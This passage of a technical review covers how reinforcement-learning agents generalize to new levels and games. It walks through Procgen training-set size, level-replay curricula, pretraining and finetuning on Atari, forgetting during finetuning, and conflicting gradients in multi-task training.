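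Seeds also make it easy to keep training and test levels apart. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes the usual Procgen setup, in which the 200 training levels use seeds 0 to 199 and the test levels start at seed 200. Because both sets come from the same generator, a much lower score on the test levels means the agent has learned something that works only on the training levels.

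When an agent is tested only on the levels it trained on, memorization can look like skill. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues trained an agent on one hand-made level of Zelda, a dungeon game in which the player fetches a key and leaves through a door. The agent scored 6.97 out of a possible 8 on that level. On the other four hand-made levels it scored between −0.58 and 0.07, and random play did better on three of them.

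### The Procgen experiments

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 games. In CoinRun, the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In Heist, the player collects colored keys in a maze to open the locks around a gem. In every game, the agent sees a 64 by 64 pixel color image and chooses from the same 15 actions. Each game has an easy and a hard setting.

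For the main experiment, Cobbe and colleagues built several training sets for each game, with between 100 and 100,000 levels. They trained agents on each set for 200 million steps and tested them on new levels. The agents learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. The algorithm, network and number of steps stayed the same, so only the number of levels differed. An agent with 100 levels averaged 2 million steps on each, while one with 100,000 levels averaged 2,000.

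Agents with small training sets overfitted strongly in almost every game. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalization gap. In many games, once the training set passed a certain size, adding levels also raised the score on the training levels themselves, which is unusual because a larger training set is normally harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to an implicit curriculum, in which agents learn skills on the easier levels that help them with the harder ones. In line with this explanation, agents trained on only one difficult level in each of eight games still earned no reward after 200 million steps.

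The experimenters also tested agents on levels that always came in the same order, as in many older games. Each episode began on the first level, and the agent moved to the next only after completing the current one. In most games, agents became competent on the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the experimenters put the levels in random order, the agents' scores fell sharply. The agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general, even though their training scores had improved steadily.

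Cobbe and colleagues also compared three sizes of one network, the largest with about 16 times as many parameters as the smallest, using training sets of 500 levels. Larger networks did better on new levels and learned faster when the agent had access to every level. A small network often used for Atari games almost completely failed to train. A low test score can therefore result from too small a network as well as too few training levels.

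One run of 200 million steps took about 24 hours on a GPU, so Cobbe and colleagues recommended smaller standard tests, with 500 levels on the hard setting or 200 levels and 25 million steps on the easy one. They chose 500 because generalization begins to appear at about that size. Most later Procgen results therefore come from agents trained on too few levels for the number of levels alone to close the gap between training and test performance.

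### Why some games need more levels

MiniGrid is a set of simple grid worlds in which an agent moves through rooms, opens doors and picks up objects. Andres, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) found in *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* that about 1,000 training levels were enough to close the gap in four MiniGrid tasks, while two Procgen games, Ninja and Climber, needed about 10,000. The researchers attribute the difference to the greater variability of Procgen levels.

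Part of that variability is visual. A MiniGrid agent receives a coded description of the nearby squares, in which a closed red door always has the same code, whereas a Procgen agent has to recognize a platform or a bomb from pixels, against many backgrounds. If a generator chooses among 20 key positions and 6 door colors, there are 120 combinations, and a thousand random levels would include nearly all of them. Adding a choice of 100 backgrounds raises the total to 12,000, and a thousand levels then cover only about 8%. An agent trained on those levels can do well on new ones only if it learns to ignore the background.

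The number of training levels an agent needs depends partly on how the levels differ, not just on how many are possible. The generators that Justesen and colleagues built could produce between about 10⁸ and 10²⁴ levels per game, so a training set could cover only a tiny fraction of them. An agent can still generalize if new levels rearrange familiar situations. It needs more training levels when the differences between levels change what it should do, or when it can't easily tell which differences matter.

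The figures of 1,000 and 10,000 are only roughly comparable, and some of the difference could come from the training method. The MiniGrid agents trained for 10 to 20 million steps with a method that combined imitation and rewards for exploration, while the Procgen agents trained for 200 million steps with PPO.

### Choosing which levels to practice on

An agent may learn more from the same training set by practicing selectively if some levels are more useful for learning than others. Justesen and colleagues tried a curriculum that raised the difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.01 after each win and lowered it by the same amount after each loss. In Frogs, a road-crossing game, agents trained with the curriculum won 57% of new levels at full difficulty, while agents trained only at full difficulty never learned to win. In Boulderdash, however, the curriculum stalled at a difficulty of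 about 0.2, and its agents scored 4.86 on the hardest new levels, compared with 8.32 for agents trained only at full difficulty.

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, developed a method, PLR, that needs no difficulty setting. It works as follows:

1. Before each episode, the algorithm decides at random whether to pick an unvisited training level or replay an old one. The probability of a replay equals the share of training levels the agent has already visited.
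2. The agent plays one episode on that level with its current policy.
3. The algorithm scores the level according to how badly the agent predicted its own return.
4. It ranks all visited levels by their latest scores and makes the highest-ranked ones more likely to come up again.
5. It also gives some weight to levels the agent has not played for a long time, because their scores are out of date.

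The score uses the agent's estimate V(s) of the return it will earn from state s. At each step, the prediction error is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

For each step t, PLR adds up the errors from that step to the end of the episode, with weights that are multiplied by γλ at each step, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. The level's score is the average absolute value of these sums. Errors should be small on levels the agent has mastered, where it correctly predicts success, and on levels far beyond its ability, where it correctly predicts failure. The largest errors should come from levels it solves only some of the time, which Jiang and colleagues expect to be the most useful for practice.

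The probability of replaying level i is

P(i) = (1 − ρ)·P_S(i) + ρ·P_C(i),

where P_S(i) is proportional to (1/rank of i)^(1/β), P_C(i) is proportional to the number of episodes since the agent last played the level, and ρ and β are settings. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, gives ρ = 0.3 and β = 0.1 for the MiniGrid experiments. Suppose the agent has visited four levels and last played them 1, 3, 6 and 10 episodes ago, in order of rank. The top-ranked level then has a 71% chance of being next, and the bottom-ranked one has a 15% chance, almost entirely because the agent has neglected it for so long.

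Jiang and colleagues report that on Procgen, with 200 training levels and 25 million steps, PLR significantly improved generalization in 10 of the 16 games compared with uniform sampling. It significantly narrowed the gap between training and test scores in only seven. PLR and uniform sampling used the same 200 levels, so the gain came from better use of a fixed training set. Combining PLR with UCB-DrAC, an earlier method that alters the game images during training, raised the average test return by more than 76% over standard baselines.

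Later curricula often try to choose levels with high regret, which they must estimate because the best possible return is usually unknown. An alternative is to choose levels by learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on the level. Learnability peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time and falls to 0.09 when it succeeds 90% of the time. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that two common estimates of regret correlate poorly with learnability. Curricula that use these estimates may therefore spend much of training on levels that are already easy or still impossible.

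### Recent curriculum results

*Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) proposes PATH, a curriculum for games whose levels can be roughly ranked by difficulty. In MiniGrid, the agent starts in an empty room, and PATH adds one to five blocks when the agent's average return passes a threshold. If the agent stays stuck for too long, PATH abandons that sequence of levels. In a possible second phase, PATH concentrates on areas where a score similar to PLR's suggests that the agent still has much to learn.

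The table shows the share of test levels solved. Within each game, the methods are compared after the same number of policy updates. ACCEL is an earlier curriculum that makes small edits to levels the agent has practiced. BipedalWalker is a simulated two-legged robot on rough ground, and Leaper is Procgen's road-crossing game.

| Test | Random sampling | PLR | ACCEL | PATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
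| MiniGrid, 1,000 random mazes | 95.0% | 97.7% | 97.6% | 99.4% |
| MiniGrid, ten hand-designed mazes | 66% | 79% | 84% | 98% |
| BipedalWalker, 1,000 random terrains | 1% | 2% | 4% | 11% |
| Leaper, 100 new levels | 57% | 45% | 51% | 66% |

Random sampling already did so well on random MiniGrid mazes that a curriculum could add little. The curriculum's advantage was much larger on the hand-designed mazes, some of which are labyrinths that random placement of blocks would rarely produce. The low scores on BipedalWalker are hard to interpret because many of the random terrains may be impossible.

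The Leaper result is weaker evidence for curricula. Liu and Chen used 300 training levels and five runs per method, and the standard error for random sampling was 13 percentage points, so PATH's nine-point lead could be due to chance. PLR and ACCEL both scored below random sampling. PATH also had extra information in this game, because Liu and Chen read the speed of the cars and logs and the number of lanes from the game's software to sort levels by difficulty.

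It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from choosing levels in sophisticated ways. In MiniGrid, PATH never reached its second phase, so its results came from moving at random from easier to harder levels as the agent mastered them. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026), a benchmark with simulated four-legged robots, examines whether an easy start explains the gains attributed to curricula.

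### How far the gap has closed

A 2020 competition tested agents on all 16 Procgen games and four new ones that the entrants had not seen. Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues (2021) describe the rules and results in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*. The organizers ran each team's training program on each game for 8 million steps, once with 200 levels and once with no limit on levels, and tested the agents on 1,000 random levels. They scaled scores so that 0 is roughly what an agent achieves without seeing the screen and 1 is roughly the best possible score.

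The winning team scored 0.608 with 200 levels and 0.768 with unlimited levels, while the organizers' PPO baseline scored 0.200 and 0.370. Teams could enter different programs for the two conditions, so the winner's difference of 0.16 only approximates how much having few levels lowered its score. Even with unlimited levels, the winner fell 0.232 short of the maximum, which more levels could not fix. The second-placed team kept PPO and reached 0.529 with 200 levels by tuning its settings and penalizing large network weights, so much of the baseline's poor generalization came from how it was set up.

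More recent work shows that some Procgen scores are hard to interpret without a comparison to random play. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) trained PPO agents on 200 levels of eight games for 8 million steps. Keshari tested the agents both by sampling actions from their policies' probabilities and by always taking the most probable action, and also measured random play on the same test levels. The table shows results for four of the games.

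| Game | Random play | Actions drawn from the policy | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In Miner, the same network scored five times as high as random play or only half as high, depending on how it chose its actions. This is probably because an agent that always takes its most probable action can repeat a mistake forever, as the earlier analysis of the epistemic POMDP predicts. Keshari did not isolate this cause, but one of the competition teams saw its agents get stuck this way. Sampling actions directly from the policy led to early deaths, so the team reduced the randomness without removing it, which improved its scores in every game.

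In Heist, the agents' score on new levels was indistinguishable from random play. Longer training, to 25 million steps, raised their score on the 200 training levels to 6.94, compared with 3.54 for random play there, but did not change their score on new levels. Keshari used little computing power, so better agents might score higher. Still, *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) calls Maze and Heist the hardest Procgen games for generalization and notes that until recently methods had achieved only minor improvements over a random walk.

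Recent experiments use different games, numbers of levels and amounts of training, so no single figure describes the remaining gap between performance on training levels and on new ones. Agents now solve nearly every new level in simple mazes, but a substantial gap remains in games with varied images and only a few hundred training levels. In the hardest of these games, an ordinary agent may show no transfer.

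### Levels outside the generator's range

These experiments can isolate the effect of the number and variety of environments because they can hold everything else fixed. Their results apply only to levels the generator can produce. The Frogs agents that won 57% of new generated levels won none of the five hand-made ones. In Solarfox, a game of collecting gems while dodging bullets, however, agents trained at full difficulty transferred well, earning 63% of the maximum score on the hardest generated levels and between 45% and 76% on the hand-made levels.

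Training on a few relevant levels can work better than training on an unlimited number of less relevant ones. In Zelda, Justesen and colleagues trained one set of agents on four hand-made levels and another on generated levels with the curriculum. On a fifth hand-made level, the agents trained on hand-made levels scored 1.91 out of a possible 8, and those trained on generated levels scored 0.96. On the hardest generated levels, the agents trained on generated levels did better, scoring 4.28 against 2.37.

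A level generator can also make two goals indistinguishable. CoinRun always places the coin at the far right, so an agent can score perfectly on new levels whether it has learned to reach the coin or just to go right. Telling the two apart requires testing the agent on levels where the coin is somewhere else.

### Certificates of generalization

A count of solved levels does not show where an agent went wrong, and a reliable count may require many test levels. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal, 2026) proposes a measure that checks each step of an agent's path. It applies to numbered series of tasks, each differing from the last by a fixed change. For example, a car has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, and its starting point moves one unit to the left in each new task.

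A certificate is a function C(s, i) that assigns a number to state s in task i. It has to satisfy four conditions:

- C is at least zero in every safe state along a demonstration.
- Within a task, C falls by more than a fixed amount ε at every step until the demonstration reaches the goal.
- C is higher at the goal of one task than at the start of the next.
- C is negative in every unsafe state.

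If C starts at 50 and has to fall by more than 1 at each step without dropping below zero, the car must reach the goal within 50 steps. It can't have hit the obstacle, because C would then have been negative. The third condition links each task to the next, so the certificate also reflects how the series changes.

In practice, a planner generates successful runs and crashes for the first few tasks, and a recurrent network learns a function that violates the conditions as little as possible. The evaluators then run an agent on later tasks and measure the percentage of steps that violate the conditions. Subramanian and colleagues tested several learning algorithms on a simulated car, with 5 training tasks and 15 new ones, and on two simulated robot arms, with 4 training tasks and 6 new ones. Algorithms with fewer violations solved more of the new tasks. Most did poorly with obstacles, and some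 runs had violation rates above 90%.

Part of this agreement follows from how the measure is defined, because every step after a collision counts as a violation. The formal guarantee covers only the demonstrations, so a low violation rate on new tasks is evidence of generalization but not proof. An agent that reached the goal by an unusual but safe route could still incur violations. The measure's main advantage is that it identifies the steps at which an agent stops making progress. It works only in deterministic environments with good demonstrations and a regular relation between tasks, which excludes most games with randomly generated levels.

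## Experiments that pretrain on several games and finetune on a new one

Unlike a new level of a familiar game, a new game can change the rules, the controls, the goal and everything on the screen, so a policy trained on other games usually plays it badly at first. Researchers therefore mostly test whether training on other games first, called pretraining, lets an agent learn the new game with less data. Many use Atari games, which draw on the same set of 18 possible actions but have little else in common.

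### Measuring the gain in sample efficiency

An agent is more sample-efficient than another if it learns the same amount from less data. Performance after a fixed amount of training and time to threshold, both introduced earlier, measure this. The Atari 100k benchmark fixes training at 100,000 steps, about two hours of play.

The same learning curves can show a small gain on one measure and a large gain on the other, because learning usually slows as scores rise. Suppose an agent trained from scratch scores 90 points after 100,000 steps and 100 points after 400,000, while a pretrained agent scores 100 points after 100,000. Pretraining raises the score at 100,000 steps by 11% but cuts the steps needed to reach 100 points by three quarters.

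Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, use a measure that takes in the whole curve:

forward transfer = (A − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

A is the pretrained agent's average success rate over its entire training in the target, and A₀ is the same average for an agent trained from scratch. In the warehouse example these averages are 67.5% and 25%, so forward transfer is 0.57. A value of 0 means pretraining made no difference, and a negative value means it lowered the average success rate.

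Atari scores need a further adjustment, because some games award thousands of points and others a few dozen. Researchers often rescale them so that random play scores 0 and a human scores 1:

normalized score = (agent − random) / (human − random).

In Assault, a shooting game, random play earns 222 points and a human earns 742, so an agent with 1,295 points has a normalized score of 2.06. Other studies divide by the score of a standard algorithm instead, so percentage gains from different studies are not directly comparable.

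### Two experiments with different results

In *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022) pretrained Rainbow agents, which use an improved version of DQN, on up to ten Atari games for a million steps in total. They then finetuned each agent for 100,000 steps on one of five new games (Pong, Assault, Battle Zone, Ms Pacman and Beam Rider) and repeated this ten times per game. Overall, agents trained from scratch did about as well as the finetuned ones.

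The study's main purpose was to compare ordinary pretraining with meta-learning, which trains an agent specifically to adapt quickly. Reptile, a meta-learning method, trains briefly on one task at a time and then moves the starting weights part of the way toward the trained weights. PEARL, another such method, keeps its weights fixed in the new task and summarizes recent experience in a short vector that the policy takes as input. On the new Atari games, Reptile did about as well as ordinary pretraining with finetuning, while PEARL did not improve. When Mandi and colleagues also finetuned PEARL's weights on three of the games, it performed about as well as the other two methods.

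Pretraining helped much more in their other two benchmarks. In CoinRun, they pretrained agents on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels and finetuned them on 20 new ones. Finetuning after ordinary pretraining gave the best results, and it clearly beat training from scratch when the pretraining set was larger. In RLBench, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, they pretrained agents on ten tasks and finetuned them on one held-out task at a time. The finetuned agents learned all five held-out tasks significantly better than agents trained from scratch. One of these tasks was lifting the lid off a saucepan, which the pretrained agent never managed before finetuning, so pretraining can help even when the zero-shot success rate is 0%.

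*Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales and Generalizes* (2022) also reported much better results on new Atari games. Its method, Scaled Q-learning, is offline, meaning that the agent learns from recordings of play without acting in the game during training. A network estimates the value of each action, and training lowers the estimates for actions missing from the recordings, because the agent cannot try them to check whether the estimates are too high. All games share an image encoder, the part of the network that turns the screen into a compact description, but each game has its own output layer.

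The researchers pretrained a network on recordings of DQN agents playing 40 games. For each new game, they kept the pretrained encoder, reset the later layers and finetuned the network on 1% of a DQN agent's recorded experience. Across Alien, Ms Pacman, Space Invaders, Star Gunner and Pong, the finetuned networks scored on average 45% higher than networks trained from scratch with the same method and data.

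| | Mandi and colleagues | Scaled Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining games | Up to 10 | 40 |
| Pretraining data | 1 million steps of play | 400 million or 2 billion recorded steps |
| Pretrained weights kept | All | Image encoder only |
| Data from the new game | 100,000 steps of the agent's own play | About 500,000 recorded steps |
| Runs | 10 per game | 1 for the main experiments |
| Result against scratch | About equal | 45% higher |

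The researchers also finetuned the Scaled Q-learning agents on modified versions of three training games for 3 million frames. Freeway had faster traffic and added buses, Hero started at level 5, and Breakout hid its bricks except just after the ball hit one. The pretrained agents did significantly better than agents with the same network trained from scratch, although each result in the comparison is based on only two runs. The pretrained agents also beat DQN agents that had trained on the modified games for 50 million frames. The DQN agents used a different network, so pretraining doesn't account for all of this 16-fold reduction in frames.

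The two studies agree where their conditions overlap. When the Scaled Q-learning agents had to learn an entirely new game, Space Invaders, through their own play, none of the pretrained networks worked well. The agents succeeded only when they had recordings of the new game or when it was a variant of an old one. The researchers suspect that exploration is the difficulty. Recordings of a DQN agent already include rewarding moves, whereas an agent that learns by playing has to find them itself, and a good image encoder does not guide that search.

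### Rehearsing the old games while learning the new one

Pretraining on other Atari games can nevertheless help an agent learn a new one faster from its own play. *On the Feasibility of Cross-Task Transfer with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) shows this with XTRA, a method that keeps training on the old games during finetuning. XTRA builds on EfficientZero, an algorithm that learns a model of the game and uses it to search through possible moves before it acts. In EfficientZero, a representation network encodes the screen, a dynamics network predicts the next encoded state and the reward, and a prediction network estimates which actions are promising and how much reward will follow.

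XTRA works as follows:

1. For each pretraining game, it trains a separate teacher on recorded play.
2. It trains a single student to reproduce the predictions of all the teachers.
3. The student plays the new game, and each update uses data from both the new game and the old ones.
4. At regular intervals, XTRA recalculates how much weight each old game should have.

The loss during finetuning, the quantity that training reduces, is

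L(new game) + η₁L(old game 1) + η₂L(old game 2) + …

XTRA sets the weights η by comparing gradients, the directions in which each game's data would push the network's parameters. It counts how often the gradients of an old game and the new one have a cosine similarity above 0.1, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. If this happens in 300 of 1,000 updates, the old game gets a weight of 0.3. This is meant to limit gradient conflict, in which improvement on one game makes performance on another worse.

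Xu and colleagues tested XTRA on five shooting games and five maze games. For each target game, they pretrained on the other four games of the same kind. The table shows average scores after 100,000 steps, as multiples of ordinary EfficientZero's score. Every version of XTRA uses the larger network.

| Method | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero from scratch | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| EfficientZero from scratch, larger network | 0.79 | 0.91 |
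| Pretraining without rehearsal | 1.04 | 1.12 |
| Rehearsal without pretraining | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Both, with all weights fixed at 1 | 1.38 | 1.04 |
| XTRA | 1.23 | 1.25 |

Without rehearsal, the pretrained agent was only 4% better on average than ordinary EfficientZero, close to the result of Mandi and colleagues. However, XTRA uses a larger network, which does worse than the standard one when both are trained from scratch. Pretraining alone raised the larger network's mean score, relative to ordinary EfficientZero, from 0.79 to 1.04, and the full method raised it to 1.23. The usual headline figure of 23% compares XTRA with the stronger baseline, so it understates how much the source data helped the larger network.

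The reweighting made results more even across games, but fixed weights gave a higher mean, in large part because of Demon Attack. In that game, the agent scored 51,046 with fixed weights, compared with 14,141 for XTRA and 11,523 for EfficientZero. XTRA's smaller gain over EfficientZero there is uncertain, because its five runs ranged from 8,051 to 27,574 and three of them fell below EfficientZero's average.

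In another test, Xu and colleagues pretrained one network on eight varied games and finetuned it on five others. XTRA's mean human-normalized score was 1.87, compared with 1.29 for EfficientZero, but the medians were almost equal, at 0.35 and 0.33. Most of the gain in the mean came from Krull and Assault, two games in which the agents already far exceeded human scores. In Seaquest, XTRA scored 750 and EfficientZero 1,100.

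### Possible reasons for the difference

These studies differ from each other in several ways, so none of them isolates the cause of their different results. But their additional tests make some explanations more likely than others.

The choice of layers to keep probably does not explain the weak result of Mandi and colleagues. When they repeated their Atari experiment keeping only the convolutional layers, which process the image, and resetting the rest, much as Scaled Q-learning does, the scores hardly changed. In XTRA, keeping only the pretrained representation network also helped only slightly. Most of the gain came from keeping the dynamics network as well, while keeping the prediction network made no significant difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that a game's dynamics are harder to learn from little data than its appearance. Mandi and colleagues used Rainbow agents, which have no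 dynamics network to carry over.

Results from CURL, an algorithm without such a model, provide some further support. When trained from scratch on the same ten games, CURL averaged 0.74 times EfficientZero's score, and after pretraining it averaged 0.72 times. But the CURL agents did not rehearse the old games, so the missing dynamics model may not be the only reason pretraining did not help.

Network size is a less convincing explanation. In Scaled Q-learning, a 101-layer ResNet, a type of image network, reached a median of 98.9% of human performance on the 40 training games, compared with 53.5% for a 50-layer version. IMPALA networks, which have a different design, got worse as they grew. The researchers finetuned only the 101-layer network on new games, so these scores do not show whether size improves transfer. XTRA worked slightly better with a larger network, but the difference was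 modest compared with the one rehearsal made during finetuning.

The amount of pretraining probably matters more. A million steps spread over ten games is about 100,000 per game, and the agents of Mandi and colleagues played even their training games well below the level of a fully trained Rainbow agent, so they had less to transfer. Mandi and colleagues also name the small number of pretraining tasks as a limitation. Scaled Q-learning used at least 10 million steps per game, while XTRA used about a million, so some methods can transfer without hundreds of millions of steps.

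XTRA's mean normalized score also rose with the number of pretraining games, from 1.23 with none to 1.65 with two, 1.74 with four and 1.87 with eight. Adding games increased both the variety and the total amount of data, so this test cannot separate their effects. On the target game Battle Zone, XTRA scored about 9,600 with two or four pretraining games, well below EfficientZero's 13,871, but 14,631 with eight.

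The similarity of the games clearly affected XTRA's results. It learned shooting games faster after pretraining on other shooting games, but after pretraining on mazes it learned them no faster than EfficientZero trained from scratch. The experiment with eight varied games is consistent with this. Assault, one of the two games with the largest gains, is a shooting game, and the pretraining set included the shooting games Carnival, Centipede and Phoenix.

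More recent work also suggests that the choice of source game matters. In the 2026 Pong results described earlier, from *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, transfer from Breakout gave no clear gain, and transfer from Space Invaders led to much worse performance. The amount of practice in the target matters too. XTRA's advantage was greatest early in training, and the 2026 robot experiment in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* found that a pretrained critic's early lead disappeared after one further round. Both findings fit the theoretical result that pretraining becomes less valuable as practice in the target increases.

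### Near and far games

To study similarity more systematically, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, graded new games by their distance from the pretraining set. Their benchmark, Atari-PB, pretrains a 50-layer ResNet on 10 million steps from 50 games and finetunes it on three groups:

- The same 50 games, which include mazes, shooting games and games of tracking an object.
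- Ten near games, which are new but belong to the same genres.
- Five far games with unfamiliar tasks. In Human Cannonball, for example, the player has to aim a projectile that gravity pulls down, and in Klax the player matches and stacks colors.

The benchmark keeps the data and the main network the same and varies what the network learns to predict. Some methods use only single images and learn, for example, to fill in masked parts. Others use video and learn which frames follow one another. A third group learns to predict the player's actions, and the last uses rewards to estimate the value of actions. The researchers then froze the image encoder and trained new layers after it, either on 50,000 frames of expert play or through 50,000 steps of the agent's own play.

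Methods that learned general features from images or video improved performance in all three groups of games. Methods that learned from actions and rewards helped in the original games, but their benefit shrank as the new games became less similar to the originals. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that objects and motion occur in every game, while knowledge of which object the player controls or what earns points may apply to only one.

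This appears to conflict with Scaled Q-learning, which learns from actions and rewards and transferred better than two methods that learned from images or frame sequences alone. But most of the five new games in that study were near games by Atari-PB's standard. For example, Ms Pacman and Alien are mazes, and the 40 training games included mazes such as Bank Heist. Scaled Q-learning also used at least 40 times as much data, and its researchers froze the encoder of one rival method, which may have held that method back.

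Atari-PB has a similar limitation because it freezes every pretrained encoder. In XTRA, a frozen representation helped early in training but later limited the agent's performance. Atari-PB is therefore better evidence of the features a network learned in pretraining than of the best performance it could reach if all its weights could change. It also scores near games relative to a DQN agent and far games relative to a Rainbow agent, so absolute scores are not comparable between the two groups, though methods can be compared within each.

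### Forgetting during finetuning

If finetuning can change all the weights, the agent can lose useful skills before it has a chance to use them. Researchers usually study forgetting as a loss of performance in old environments, but Wołczyk and colleagues show that it can also harm learning in the target environment.

They divide the target's states into those near the start of an episode and those the agent reaches only later. In a **state coverage gap**, the pretrained agent performs well in the later states but has not learned the early ones. For example, a robot can pick up and move an object but now has to open a drawer first. While it learns to open the drawer, the updates to its network damage its ability to handle the object. In an **imperfect cloning gap**, the agent is a slightly inaccurate copy of an expert. It performs reasonably well everywhere, but its errors accumulate, so it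 rarely reaches the later states. It then practices mostly in the early states, and its skill in the later ones decays.

A small example from the paper makes the mechanism visible. An agent walks right from its home to an apple and then left to return. It observes the number −c on the way out and c on the way back, and moves right with probability

σ(w × observation + b),

where σ turns any number into a probability and w and b are the only two weights. Suppose both start at zero and pretraining covers only the way back. If c = 0.1, the two observations are almost the same, so pretraining mostly lowers b, to about −3. The agent now moves left about 95% of the time in both directions. To learn the way out, it has to raise b to about +3, after which it also moves right about 94% of the time on the way back. If c = 1, pretraining changes w and b equally, and later updates on the way out leave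 its behavior on the way back unchanged.

In their experiments with this task, Wołczyk and colleagues found more forgetting at small values of c, as this calculation predicts. Forgetting also worsened as they moved the apple farther away, because the agent reached it less often early in training and had less practice on the way back.

### Remedies for forgetting

The paper tests four established remedies:

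- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds the penalty Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ* − θᵢ)², where θᵢ* is a pretrained weight, θᵢ is its current value and Fᵢ measures how much it matters to the pretrained policy.
- Behavioral cloning penalizes the agent if its action probabilities depart from those of the pretrained policy in a stored set of earlier states.
- Kickstarting applies the same kind of penalty in the states the agent currently visits.
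- Episodic memory keeps old experience among the data from which the agent learns.

The largest test used NetHack, a dungeon game that generates new levels for every run. The pretrained policy had learned to imitate a rule-based bot from 115 billion steps of play, but it rarely left the first dungeon level, while the bot went much deeper. The table shows average scores for one type of character.

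| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Pretrained policy, no finetuning | 5,218 |
| From scratch | 776 |
| Ordinary finetuning | 647 |
| Finetuning with EWC | 3,976 |
| Finetuning with behavioral cloning | 7,610 |
| Finetuning with kickstarting | 10,588 |

Ordinary finetuning destroyed almost all the benefit of pretraining and left the agent slightly worse than one trained from scratch. With kickstarting, the same pretrained policy doubled its score. The kickstarting penalty may not explain all of the difference, because the researchers also turned off a bonus for random behavior in the runs that used remedies such as kickstarting.

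Kickstarting failed in the other two environments, which both had a state coverage gap. It pulls the agent toward the pretrained policy even in early states where that policy never learned what to do. Behavioral cloning avoids this because its stored states come from the part of the task the policy had mastered. Behavioral cloning also better preserved the agent's skill at a box-pushing puzzle deep in NetHack, which a kickstarted agent does not reach at first and so does not practice.

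In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers pretrained an agent from the seventh room onward and then finetuned it from the first room. With ordinary finetuning, its success rate in the seventh room fell considerably and began to recover only when the agent reached that room again, after about 20 million steps. With behavioral cloning, the rate stayed close to its original level, and the agent achieved a higher overall return.

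The third environment was a simulated robot arm that had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a bolt and push another object around a wall. The pretrained agent had mastered the last two stages. Ordinary finetuning performed almost the same as training from scratch, while with behavioral cloning the agent completed all four stages 80% of the time. Episodic memory and EWC also helped, but less. After 100,000 steps of ordinary finetuning, the agent still gave a high probability to some of the correct actions in the final stage, but it had lost enough skill that its success rate there was already zero.

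Forgetting may also have contributed to the weak Atari results. Xu and colleagues argue that an agent's poor early play in a new game produces large weight changes that erase what it learned in pretraining, which would explain why rehearsal helped XTRA. But rehearsal also raised the mean score of an agent with no pretraining to forget, from 0.79 to 0.96, so some of the benefit must come from the additional data.

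Preserving old skills can be a mistake when the new task does not need them. On three RLBench tasks, Mandi and colleagues found that agents did better when they finetuned on the new task alone than when they also kept training on the old ones. They suggest that an agent trained only on the new task can discard irrelevant skills and use the whole network for that task. Preserving old skills also holds an agent back if its pretrained policy was poor. Wołczyk and colleagues note that it can be hard to identify the states in which the old behavior is worth keeping.

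## Experiments in which training on several tasks slows or harms learning

An agent that trains on all its tasks in one run keeps practicing each of them, which avoids much of the forgetting that finetuning can cause. But the tasks share a network, so an update that improves performance on one task can reduce it on another. The negative transfer gap defined earlier also applies here, with the other tasks as the source data. Most of these experiments test agents on the same tasks they trained on, so they show whether joint training produces skills worth transferring but don't measure how well those skills work in a new environment.

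Researchers have proposed three main causes of the harm: the tasks' gradients conflict, one task's larger rewards dominate the updates, or the network is too small for all the tasks.

### Conflicting gradients

Suppose a network has only two weights and is learning to open a drawer and press a button. The drawer task improves fastest if the weights move in the direction (1, 0), and the button task if they move in the direction (−2, 1). Plain joint training adds the two directions and moves the weights by (−1, 1). For a small step, the effect on each task is roughly the dot product of the step with that task's direction. This gives −1 for the drawer and +3 for the button, so the agent gets worse at opening the drawer.

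Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed a remedy, PCGrad. When two directions g₁ and g₂ have a negative dot product, PCGrad removes from each the part that opposes the other. For g₁ the result is

g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂.

In the example, the dot product is −2 and |g₂|² is 5. The drawer direction becomes (1, 0) + 0.4 × (−2, 1) = (0.2, 0.4), and the button direction becomes (−2, 1) + 2 × (1, 0) = (0, 1). Their sum, (0.2, 1.4), improves both tasks.

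| Step | Effect on drawer | Effect on button | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum (−1, 1) | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| After projection (0.2, 1.4) | +0.2 | +1 | +1.2 |

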